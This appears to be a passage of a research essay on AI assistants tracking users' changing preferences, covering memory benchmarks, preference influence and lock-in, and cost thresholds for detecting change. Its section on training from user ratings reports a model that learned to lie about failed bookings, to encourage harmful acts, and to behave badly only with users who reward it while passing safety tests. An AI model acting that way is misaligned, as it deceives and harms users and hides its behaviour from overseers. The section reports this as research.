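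Li and colleagues tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers about changed preferences were the outdated reply, compared with 25% if they had chosen evenly among the wrong replies. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

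Both differences are small. The first is about three extra outdated answers per hundred questions about changed preferences. The models also got about 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of the difficulty did not come from tracking changes.

The first difference also depends heavily on which model wrote the questions. Outdated replies made up 38.2% of errors on the 981 questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, which is about what chance would produce. The gap in accuracy was more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three sets of questions.

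The way Li and colleagues selected the questions makes the results harder to interpret. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, and 9.4% of candidates passed. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. But it also favoured questions where the correct reply looks less natural than the others, which helps explain how so many models scored below chance. With a looser filter, which required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points and outdated replies made up 54.3% of errors. We therefore shouldn't treat 29.2% as an estimate of how often models rely on old preferences in ordinary use.

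The simulated users are another limitation, since language models invented both the life events and the resulting preferences. To check that the changes made sense, the researchers took 60 of the questions and showed three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference from five options in 86.7% of cases. So people can usually infer the changes, at least when they know which preference to think about.

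Real people's preferences are less predictable than those in HorizonBench. In the human survey, most events did not bring large changes in several preferences. Someone whose restaurant burns down might like stories just as much afterwards. An assistant that routinely inferred new preferences from such events would often overestimate how much people had changed, so some of the caution that lowers models' scores on HorizonBench might be good for real users. The multiple-choice format also prevented models from asking the user.

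### Why the errors look like staleness

Li and colleagues tested whether models fail to find the evidence of a change or fail to use it. They took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. Neither did better than with the full history. Astra's score fell from 28.5% to 27.0%, and Argon's fell from 63.5% to 58.0%.

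The researchers then added one sentence in which the user said their preference had changed and what it was now. Astra's score rose by 22 points and Argon's by 11. As a control, they tried an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox, which made almost no difference to Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points. So some of Argon's improvement may have had nothing to do with what the user said about the preference.

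We would expect these gains from staleness. If the models had detected the change but discounted it because they treated the user as unreliable, that would also have been a reason to discount the user's statement. In 109 of the 200 cases, the life event was the only evidence of a change, so the user had not yet made any choices for a model to discount. Adding the sentence raised Astra's score on those questions from 20.2% to 46.8%.

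The results don't rule out distrust in every case. In the other 91 cases, the user had expressed the new preference in a later conversation, but Astra still answered only 35.2% correctly before the researchers added the sentence. Even when the user had stated the change outright, it gave the outdated reply to about a quarter of the 200 questions. But there are more ordinary explanations. The replies don't always express the intended preference clearly. When Astra and Argon read individual replies, they correctly named the preference behind them only about 82% of the time. Dey and colleagues also found that a model can detect that a preference has changed and still write a reply that follows the old one.

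Memory tools didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried three search methods that retrieved the ten messages most relevant to the question, and all three lowered accuracy for the five models tested. A message about a fire isn't very similar to a question about nerves before a debate, so a search based on similarity is unlikely to find it.

Astra and Argon also scored lower when they answered from notes than when they answered from the conversations themselves. They read the relevant conversations and wrote notes about the user, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. Answering from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0% respectively. If a model doesn't recognise a change while writing its notes, it may be unable to do so later, because the notes leave out the evidence.

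### When the user's question assumes the old situation

HorizonBench tests whether a model infers a new preference. A model may also detect a change but still go along with a question that assumes nothing has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mentions breaking a leg.

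Each scenario comes with three kinds of question. The first is a direct question about whether the old information is still true. The second is an open request, such as for help planning this week's commute. The third assumes that nothing has changed, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for a bike that the user rides every day. In scenarios where both remarks were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave good answers to 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the open requests, but only 30% of the questions that assumed nothing had changed. When the change followed less directly, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%.

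An assistant can pass a direct test of its memory and still act on outdated information when the user's wording suggests an old preference. This matters for people who keep using familiar phrases after their preferences change. If someone who has gone back to eating meat asks for "the usual shop", the assistant may take that to mean their old vegetarian order and send lentils.

However, some failures on these questions would not be mistakes in practice. Someone with a broken leg may want a maintenance plan so that the bike is ready when they recover. Refusing because they can't ride yet would be closer to paternalism than giving them the plan. A broken leg also heals, so the change in how the person wants to commute is better described as context-dependent than as drift.

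Chao and colleagues also tested how memory software handled the changes. LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested, often stored the new information without retiring the old. When new evidence undermined an old entry and LightMem retrieved that entry, it marked the entry for updating only 3.3% of the time. On direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but ranked the old evidence first in 88.2%.

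The researchers built a prototype that decides whether old entries still hold as soon as new information comes in. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was much better at rejecting outdated assumptions, but it handled only 32% to 43% of open requests correctly. Marking an entry as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that the model works out what to do instead.

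Users can also announce so many changes that an assistant fails to keep track of them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark in which simulated users say openly that they have changed or dropped a preference, activity or goal. In the longest version, which covers three months, the average user makes about 1,170 changes, 37% of which update or delete something earlier rather than add something new. One user, for example, gets bored of Christopher Nolan's films and should get different recommendations from then on.

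Most memory tests only check whether an answer contains the right information, so an assistant can mention an outdated preference without losing points. Memora's score subtracts a penalty for this:

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

P is the share of required current information that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated information that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the proportion of the question's checks that concern outdated information. For example, an answer that should include four current facts and leave out one old one scores 0.8 if it includes all five. Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems, and found that the models frequently reused invalid memories and that the memory systems helped only slightly. Plainly stating a change may therefore be less effective over months of use than in HorizonBench's short test, where the models saw only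 the relevant conversations.

None of these benchmarks tests for paternalism directly. A better test would compare two simulated users who state the same change of preference and then act on it repeatedly, one with a steady history and one who had often departed from their old preference before. A model could reasonably need more evidence from the erratic user. The warning sign of paternalism would be if the model gave less weight to each new choice because the earlier ones had also disagreed with its notes.

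## When the assistant itself causes the change

An assistant can classify a change correctly and still be responsible for it. Suppose a person orders steak once, on a tired evening, and the assistant mistakes this for a changed preference and puts steak on the standing menu. The person is busy and eats what arrives. Two months later they have come to like steak, and say so when the assistant asks. The assistant is now right to record a changed preference, but the preference changed only because of its earlier mistake.

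Influence is a change in the person's preference caused by the assistant's own actions. The errors described so far could be checked against the person's preference, but here the assistant's mistake changes that preference.

### From a whim to a lasting change

To see how the loop works, we need an assumption about how tastes respond to experience. Carroll and colleagues use a simple one in an example based on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A player comes to like whichever task they do, and each onion they deliver moves their preference half of the remaining way towards delivering onions. That is very fast for a real taste, so suppose instead that each dinner moves the amount of protein a person wants 5% of the way towards the amount they ate. (The 5% is invented.)

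The person wants 30 grams but orders 50 on one tired evening. At a learning rate of 0.9, the assistant raises its estimate to 48 and plans the menu around that. If the person says nothing more, they want about 39 grams after 14 dinners and about 46 after 45. If the assistant asks after the 45th dinner, their answer will be within 2 grams of its estimate, even though the estimate was 18 grams too high when the assistant made it. It will look from the record as if the assistant noticed a change early.

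If the person stops giving feedback, the size of the lasting change depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.095, the same lapse raises the menu to only about 32 grams, and the person's taste settles there too. But if the person tells the assistant every evening how much they would have liked, even an assistant with a rate of 0.9 soon corrects itself, and the menu and the person's taste settle at about 31 grams. The loop therefore occurs only if the assistant over-updates and the person stops giving feedback. People must also grow fonder of what they are served, and repetition can just as easily put someone off a food.

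Something similar may happen with beliefs. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a paper on chatbots and psychosis, argues that a chatbot that validates whatever a user believes can create a feedback loop that reinforces delusions and isolates the user from people who might disagree. The paper proposes this mechanism but doesn't measure it. *Position* (2026) describes reports in which users expressed fear or uncertainty about what they were experiencing, but the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of acting on that feedback.

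### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person might be in
- A, the actions open to the assistant
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
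- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

An ordinary decision process has one reward function, but here the same step can have a different score for each cognitive state. The definition doesn't specify which score counts, so the designer has to choose. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

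They define an assistant as influencing a person's preferences if those preferences would have developed differently under an assistant that always does nothing. This definition includes side effects, so the steak menu counts even though the assistant never aimed to change anyone's taste. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it changes how preferences develop.

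### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each step as follows:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

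Suppose the designer scores each step by the preference Bob has at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, but Bob has changed by the next step and gives every later one 100. Over H steps the total is 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but converting Bob scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). The assistant can choose to convert Bob without any mistaken belief about him, because it correctly predicts that he will change and then be pleased.

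Scoring every step by Bob's initial preference removes the problem here. If Bob starts out as natural Bob, showing him conspiracy theories scores −1,000 over ten steps and inaction scores 100, so the assistant leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, showing him conspiracy theories scores 1,000 and inaction scores −1,000. The assistant then keeps showing them to him, and if he recovers, it converts him again.

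Lock-in is behaviour that keeps a person at, or returns them to, the preference the assistant first learned. It has the same effect as under-updating, but the assistant may have correctly detected that Bob has changed. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because while he is locked in he will ask for more of the same.

Lock-in can also mean keeping someone from trying new things. In the Overcooked example, a player who likes only delivering plates might pick up an onion because it is on the way. Doing so would make them like onions more. Their initial preference would count that change as a loss, so the robot has a reason to block them from the onions.

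Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't always protect them from being changed either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that rapid updates to an assistant's model of the user could partly prevent lock-in. These updates should help when someone changes independently of the assistant, but in the steak example with a silent person, faster updating increased the assistant's lasting effect.

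The same paper cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of past, present and anticipated future selves. In Bob's case, if his two states get equal weight, conspiracy theories score 0 on average and inaction scores −45, so the assistant converts him. To prevent this, natural Bob's values would need about 65% of the weight. Because the assistant can decide which future self Bob will have, counting that self's values gives the assistant a reason to create it.

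### Whether converted Bob's happiness counts

Someone might accept that the assistant should convert Bob, because he spends nine of the ten steps happier than he would have been. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes we can add scores over time and compare them between different states of the same person, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

They also construct a case in which adding the scores overrides a unanimous preference. The person scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in the other. They prefer inaction in both states but score both actions higher in the second, which they reach only if the assistant influences them. Over ten steps, the assistant can score 185 points by influencing the person until the last step, compared with 50 for leaving them alone.

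These scores are learned from ratings, so higher scores don't establish that the person's life is going better, since the person may have become a more generous rater. If the scores did measure how well the person's life was going, there might be a case for making them better off against their wishes. Without that assurance, the example is a good reason to distrust an assistant that maximises the total.

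Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans would protect Bob, since converting him is worthwhile only from the third step. Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns a high score at first but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so an assistant with a longer horizon would avoid it. But a longer horizon can also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building a habit.

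A system may also plan further ahead than its design suggests. Carroll and colleagues show that if a recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted long-term result, and developers repeatedly retrain it on the outcomes, it can end up with the same policy as one that plans for the long term. This requires accurate predictions and a fairly stable environment.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

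Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the result of each when Bob starts in his natural state. The assistant plans at least three steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | Preference that scores each step | What happens to Bob | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one he has at that step | Converted | Influence that later preferences reward |
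| Final reward | The one he ends with | Converted | The same, with no weight on earlier objections |
| Myopic reward | His current one, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Quick influence, and keeping him converted if he already is |
| Initial reward | The one he starts with | Left alone | Lock-in |
| Privileged reward | One the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Holding him to the designer's choice |
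| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the assistant | Left alone | No credit for improvements the assistant helps bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | His current one, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Left alone | Inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could reach, each with a veto | Left alone | Inaction |

The real-time and final objectives carry a risk like that of over-updating, because they count a preference the assistant produced as fully as any other. Final reward is the more extreme of the two, since even in a single step, converting Bob scores 100 by his new preferences, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The comparison requires some simplifying assumptions, but it explains why training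 could reward flattery.

Initial and privileged reward carry a risk like that of under-updating because they hold the person to one preference, either the first one the assistant learned or one a designer chose. Myopic reward can fail in either direction, since it permits clickbait and also keeps Bob converted once he has changed.

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid both errors. It evaluates the assistant using the preferences the person would have developed without it, so natural changes count but changes the assistant caused do not. However, someone has to estimate what those preferences would have been. The method also fails in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

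Carroll and colleagues judged how acceptable the behaviour produced by each objective was in five toy examples. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the last two objectives in the table, were the only ones that never produced behaviour the researchers considered clearly undesirable. Constrained real-time reward avoided it by selecting the do-nothing option in all five examples, and ParetoUD selected that option in four.

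### Influence that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the only objective of the eight designed to allow influence when it is unambiguously desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π, judged throughout by cognitive state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one preference without being worse by another.

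This can permit a large change in what a person wants. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant could encourage either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but present-day Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Bob's two states disagree. Each time the assistant shows a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, the total falls by 110 for natural Bob and rises by 200 for converted Bob. Natural Bob's veto rules out showing it, and would do so even if he lost 1 point and converted Bob gained a million. The rule never compares the sizes of gains and losses, so it avoids the disputed assumption behind real-time reward, but a trivial objection can block a large benefit.

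Every preference the person could reach has a veto, including those they would reach only if the assistant manipulated them. The more ways a person could change, the more likely it is that one of these preferences rules out a given action. A preference the person has abandoned on their own can also keep its veto. If a vegetarian goes back to eating meat without the assistant's influence, their old preference can still block a steak menu. A rule meant to prevent illegitimate influence can therefore cause the assistant to under-update after a legitimate change.

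The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a standing order for lentils continues unless the assistant cancels it, inaction delivers lentils, and the vegetarian self can insist on them. If inaction means having no assistant, the assistant's choices are compared with whatever the person would have bought on their own. Carroll and colleagues admit that the do-nothing policy is hard to specify in practice. They also suggest that if only inaction passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

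*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a less strict rule. The rule compares the person's expected preferences under the assistant with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over a period and how much it can grow at each step. This allows some influence without unanimous agreement. But the limits depend on the size and speed of a change, not on whether it is good, so a limit tight enough to protect Bob might also stop a good teacher.

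### Training language models on users' ratings

All of these examples assume an assistant that finds the best policy for its objective. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training would produce harmful influence. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and initially well-behaved model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

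Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, and to encourage users in therapy-style conversations who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

The experiment closest to the steak loop involved users who were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The experiment shows a model learning to change what people do because the change raises the ratings they give, but it doesn't show that their preferences had changed permanently.

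In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behave badly only with them. Tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An assistant with a detailed memory of each user has much more information for telling users apart, so good average behaviour would be weak evidence that it treats everyone well.

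Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking experiment, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried planning over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Their results therefore support the claim that ratings can reward influence, but not the prediction that assistants will influence people more when they plan further ahead.

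*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study of real-world conversations with language models, found that people rated conversations favourably when these could distort their beliefs, values or actions. When there were signs that an assistant had actually distorted someone's values or actions, ratings were below the baseline. This fits the worry that people like such replies at first and object later. But regret was one of these signs, and people who express regret will tend to give low ratings. Someone who was happy that their values had changed would be much harder to detect.

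*The Company You Keep* (2026) cites research from 2025 and 2026 reporting that sycophantic assistants can make people less willing to resolve conflicts and give them an inflated view of themselves. How long these effects last matters here, because an inflated self-image that fades overnight is not drift.

### Teaching also changes what people want

A natural response is to discount any preference that the assistant caused. If months of steak dinners would have made the person like steak whether or not that was good for them, their liking it doesn't show that the assistant was right to serve it. Counting the new preference in full would also reward the assistant for creating it.

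Teaching and good advice also change preferences. Someone whose assistant teaches them to cook vegetables well may come to love food they used to avoid. If the assistant discounted every preference it had helped to form, it would keep treating them as someone who dislikes vegetables. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes a similar point, that anchoring people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they grow.

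Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to write a rule that separates the two. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and would want them even when tired. Her scores and the way her state changes are identical to Bob's. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana but the assistant should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only this information can get both cases right. Under ParetoUD, the trainer would not nudge Diana.

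The difference has to come from something the numbers leave out, most obviously how the change happens. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the assistant's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values, or if the change follows from correcting a factual mistake. These exceptions keep most teaching from being counted as distortion. The user's feeling that the new view is their own is the weakest part of the test, because successful manipulation produces that feeling too. It is more informative to ask whether the assistant told the truth, gave reasons and left the person free to disagree.

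The steak loop fails that test, since nobody gave the person a reason to eat steak. But people come to like many foods just by eating them, and that is usually fine. If the person had asked for help getting used to lentils, serving lentils repeatedly would have been right. The steak was a problem because the person never asked for the change and the assistant wrongly believed they had.

The assistant can still serve steak now, since the person does like it and withholding it would punish them for the assistant's mistake. But serving it doesn't require treating their new taste as evidence that the assistant read the first order correctly, or as a success to reward in training.

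That answer is harder to accept in Bob's case. He now wants more of the material that changed him, so each time the assistant gives it to him, he becomes less likely to recover.

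## Whether one error is worse than the other

Suppose an assistant ordering groceries for a vegetarian estimates a 40% chance that the person has gone back to eating meat. It should order lentils unless unwanted lentils would be much worse than unwanted meat. In that case, it should order meat, even though the person probably still wants vegetarian food.

### The evidence threshold

Suppose that adapting wrongly costs A, holding wrongly to the old preference costs H, and the probability of drift is p. Adapting is a mistake only if the preference hasn't changed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. The expected cost of holding is p × H. The assistant should adapt when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to

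p > A / (A + H)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. The assistant acts on the new preference when the probability of drift is above this threshold, which is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same rule for classifiers and notes that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

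A is how much worse off the person is if the assistant adapts than if it holds, given that the preference hasn't changed. H is how much worse off they are if it holds than if it adapts, given that the preference has changed. Elkan warns that people often get such differences wrong by measuring different losses from different baselines. Suppose a week of the wrong dinners makes the person 10 units worse off, and changing the menu makes them 4 units worse off whether or not the change was right. Then A is 14 and H is 6, so the threshold for adapting is 70%, even though the wrong dinners are equally bad either way.

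The threshold depends only on how harmful one error is relative to the other, so high stakes don't move it by themselves. Keswani and colleagues point out that a recommender with an outdated idea of someone's taste in films does little harm, while a system that allocates kidneys by a policy the person has since replaced with a fairer one could do a great deal. But a kidney allocated on a passing opinion is just as hard to take back. Higher stakes on both sides are a reason to get better evidence, but not to favor either interpretation without it.

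Often nobody knows how much worse one error is than the other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to whether a donated kidney should be offered in the usual waiting-list order. It tries seven values for this ratio, and the threshold ranges from 10% to 91%. A designer could do the same to see whether the choice of ratio changes what an assistant does.

### Counting departures

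Suppose that a person with the old preference departs from it one evening in five, and that a person whose preference has changed does so four evenings in five. Each departure is four times as likely after a change, so it multiplies the odds of a change by 4. If the probability of a change was 1% just before a run of departures, the odds after n of them are

(0.01 / 0.99) × 4ⁿ

The table converts these odds to probabilities, and also shows what happens if the probability started at 17.5%.

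| Departures in a row | Probability of drift, starting from 1% | Probability of drift, starting from 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 46% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 77% |
| 3 | 39% | 93% |
| 4 | 72% | 98% |
| 5 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 97.6% | 99.9% |

If the assistant starts with a 1% probability that the user's preferences have changed, and the two mistakes are equally bad, it should adapt after four departures from the old preferences. If adapting to noise is twenty times as bad as missing a real change, it should wait until the probability reaches 95.2%, which takes six departures. If missing a real change is twenty times as bad as adapting to noise, the threshold falls to 4.8%, which takes two.

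A 400-fold difference in the relative harm of the two errors changes the number of departures the assistant needs only from two to six. The effect is this small because each departure is strong evidence. If people departed only two evenings in five after a change, each departure would only double the odds, and the assistant would need three, seven or eleven departures, depending on the relative harm of the errors.

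The 17.5% is the earlier estimate of how often a planned event changes several preferences, and it is only a rough starting point for someone who has just been through a life event. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks without ever saying so. With this starting point, and if both errors are equally bad, two departures are enough to treat the preferences as changed. The life event multiplies the odds of a change by 21, which affects the decision as much as making wrongful holding 21 times as bad.

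If holding wrongly is twenty times as bad, 17.5% is already above the threshold, and the assistant should adapt before it sees any departure. That conclusion makes sense only if the assistant knows what to adapt to. A promotion or a divorce suggests that something may have changed, but the assistant learns what changed from the steak orders.

All these counts are too low if lapses come in runs, because the formula treats every order as independent evidence. Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat related clues as independent and so produce probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. These classifiers still tend to rank cases in the right order, so Elkan recommends finding a threshold by trial instead of using the theoretical one. A developer with records of many users could do this, but an assistant with one user has very few past changes to test a threshold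 on.

### Deciding again every evening

The threshold rule treats the decision as a single event, but an assistant can wait and adapt later. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this repeated decision. It grew out of factory quality control, where someone monitors a stream of measurements to detect a faulty machine as soon as possible without stopping the line unnecessarily.

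In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev wrote the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give it as

P(T < ν) + λ × E[(T − ν)⁺]

Here ν is the time of the change and T is the time when the observer declares one. The first term is the probability of a false alarm, and the second is the average delay multiplied by λ, which sets how much each step of delay matters. For the assistant, a false alarm is over-updating and delay is under-updating.

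Shiryaev assumed that a change has the same small chance ρ of happening at every step, and that observations are independent, with known probabilities before and after the change. Before each dinner, the assistant raises its probability of drift from p to p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ, because the preference may have changed since yesterday. After the order arrives, it applies Bayes' rule:

new p = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

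L is how many times more likely the order is after a change than before one. In our example, L is 4 for a departure and ¼ for an ordinary dinner. Shiryaev proved that the best policy is to declare a change as soon as p reaches a fixed threshold.

The constant ρ keeps the assistant from becoming certain that nothing has changed. If ρ is 0.75%, then during a long run of vegetarian dinners the probability of drift just before the next dinner settles at about 1%, the worked example's starting value. Four departures then raise it to 77%, slightly more than in the table, because the change may also have happened partway through those four dinners.

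H now depends on how long the assistant holds, so the threshold is no longer simply A / (A + H). If one more dinner of delay causes a loss of h, the assistant should never wait for more certainty than A / (A + h), because holding tonight has an expected loss of p × h, plus the loss from any mistakes that follow tomorrow.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that requiring more certainty before declaring a change delays its detection. They simulated a signal whose average shifts by one standard deviation of its noise. Raising the threshold for declaring a change from 80% to 99% cut the probability of a false alarm from 12.2% to 0.56%, but doubled the average delay from 6.9 observations to 13.9. In another illustration, the shift was a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting it took about 500 observations. At one dinner a day, that is more than 16 months,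 so an assistant may be unable to detect a slight change in taste from orders alone.

An older method, the cumulative sum (CuSum), doesn't need an estimate of how often preferences change. It adds up the evidence for a change, keeping the total at zero or above. In the dinner example, this means adding 1 for each departure, subtracting 1 for each ordinary dinner, and changing the menu when the count reaches a chosen number. The averages below follow from the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

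| Count at which the menu changes | Dinners between false alarms, if the preference never changes | Dinners to notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |

Raising the count required before the assistant acts by one point cuts false alarms to about a quarter and delays the response to a real change by less than two dinners. A rule that looks reasonable for one decision can look much worse when the assistant applies it every night. If the assistant acted on a count of two, it would change the menu about once a month for someone whose tastes never changed.

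Suppose a real change happens about once every 100 dinners, a false alarm spoils seven dinners, and each dinner of delay spoils one. A count of four then spoils roughly 7.4 dinners in every 100, compared with 9.6 for a count of three and 8.1 for a count of five.

Stopping the count at zero lets the assistant respond to a change much sooner. *Many Steps into One* (2026) analyses agents that store and reuse procedures, under a rule that adds a credit for each success and removes one for each failure. After a change, the average delay is the accumulated credit divided by 2q − 1, where q is the new failure rate. In our example, the assistant would accumulate about 108 credits over 180 dinners under the old preference, and would need another 180 dinners to lose them. With a floor of zero and a trigger of four, it needs about six dinners.

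### Whether delay keeps getting more expensive

These calculations take the costs as given. Several arguments try to show that one of them is generally larger.

One argument is that mistaking changed preferences for noise will eventually be the worse error, if harm grows with the size of the error. An assistant that mistakes noise for change is off by a limited amount, while one that never updates can fall further and further behind the user's preferences.

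But harm isn't always proportional to the delay. Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty of (βᵈ − 1) / (β − 1) for d steps of delay. The penalty for a delay of 30 dinners is about 164 times the penalty for a delay of one when β is 1.1, but less than 10 times when β is 0.9. Financial losses can compound, as in the first case. Boredom with lentils is probably more like the second, because the person soon starts buying their own dinner.

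If an assistant wrongly switches someone to a steak menu, the steaks keep arriving until someone corrects the mistake, so the harm from over-updating can accumulate too. The argument from accumulating harm is decisive against an assistant that never adapts. Otherwise, it supports a lower threshold for updating mainly where the damage from an outdated plan compounds, as with monthly payments into an investment the person no longer wants.

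### Actions that cannot be undone

An assistant that mistakes a changed preference for noise can usually adapt later, but one that mistakes noise for a changed preference may already have done something it can't undo, such as selling the person's bicycle. This is a reason to require more evidence before an irreversible change.

In the case of the vegetable box with the six-month waiting list, an unwanted weekly box can be counted as a loss of 1, and going without wanted boxes for six months as a loss of 26. After four departures the probability of drift is 72%, so cancelling now has an expected loss of 0.28 × 26, or about 7. Waiting a week has an expected loss of 0.72, plus a small remaining risk of error, and lets the assistant see seven more dinners. The assistant should wait, although it would already have changed the menu if the two errors were equally bad.

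However, holding can also be irreversible. If an assistant lets a two-year lease renew because the person used to love the city, it commits them as firmly as if it had given notice. The same is true if it lets an application deadline pass because the person used to have no interest in the course. Irreversibility is a reason to choose whichever option leaves the other open. That is often holding, but near a deadline it can easily be adapting.

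### Mistakes that nobody reports

Someone who wants lentils and suddenly gets steak is surprised and complains. Someone who has gone off lentils but keeps getting them may put up with it, or assume that the assistant can't do any better. If so, wrongful holding lasts longer and does more harm in total. Suppose people report an unwanted change after three dinners on average, but take 30 to report that they are still getting food they no longer want. Even if each wrong dinner is equally bad, H is then ten times A, and the threshold falls to 9%.

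The same difference could mislead developers. If they tune an assistant by counting complaints, they will see most of its over-updating but little of its under-updating, and will make it too reluctant to adapt.

Which mistake is harder to notice depends on the case, though. A person who has changed their mind knows what they want now and may object at once if the assistant keeps suggesting lentils. But if it quietly reduces a savings transfer after a few expensive dinners, they may not notice for months. The argument for adapting readily is strongest for recommendations, because people rarely complain about films or jobs they were never shown. For background changes, such as those to transfers and privacy settings, the same reasoning favours leaving things as they are.

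### Overruling the person

Someone might also object to wrongful holding on moral grounds. People are entitled to run their own lives, so an assistant that blocks a choice because it considers the choice a mistake has wronged the person, even if the lentils turn out to be good for them. An assistant that over-updates wastes their food, but it is at least trying to follow their wishes. On this view, wrongful holding includes a moral wrong that over-updating doesn't.

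The argument doesn't cover every case in which an assistant wrongly sticks to an old preference. An assistant that never heard about the change hasn't overruled anyone. Over-updating can also wrong the person, since it can replace a plan they thought about carefully with one the assistant inferred from how they acted on a few tired evenings. The wrong is in acting against something the person has decided, and either error can involve that. So the argument strongly supports following express instructions, but it gives very little guidance when the assistant is only inferring what the person wants.

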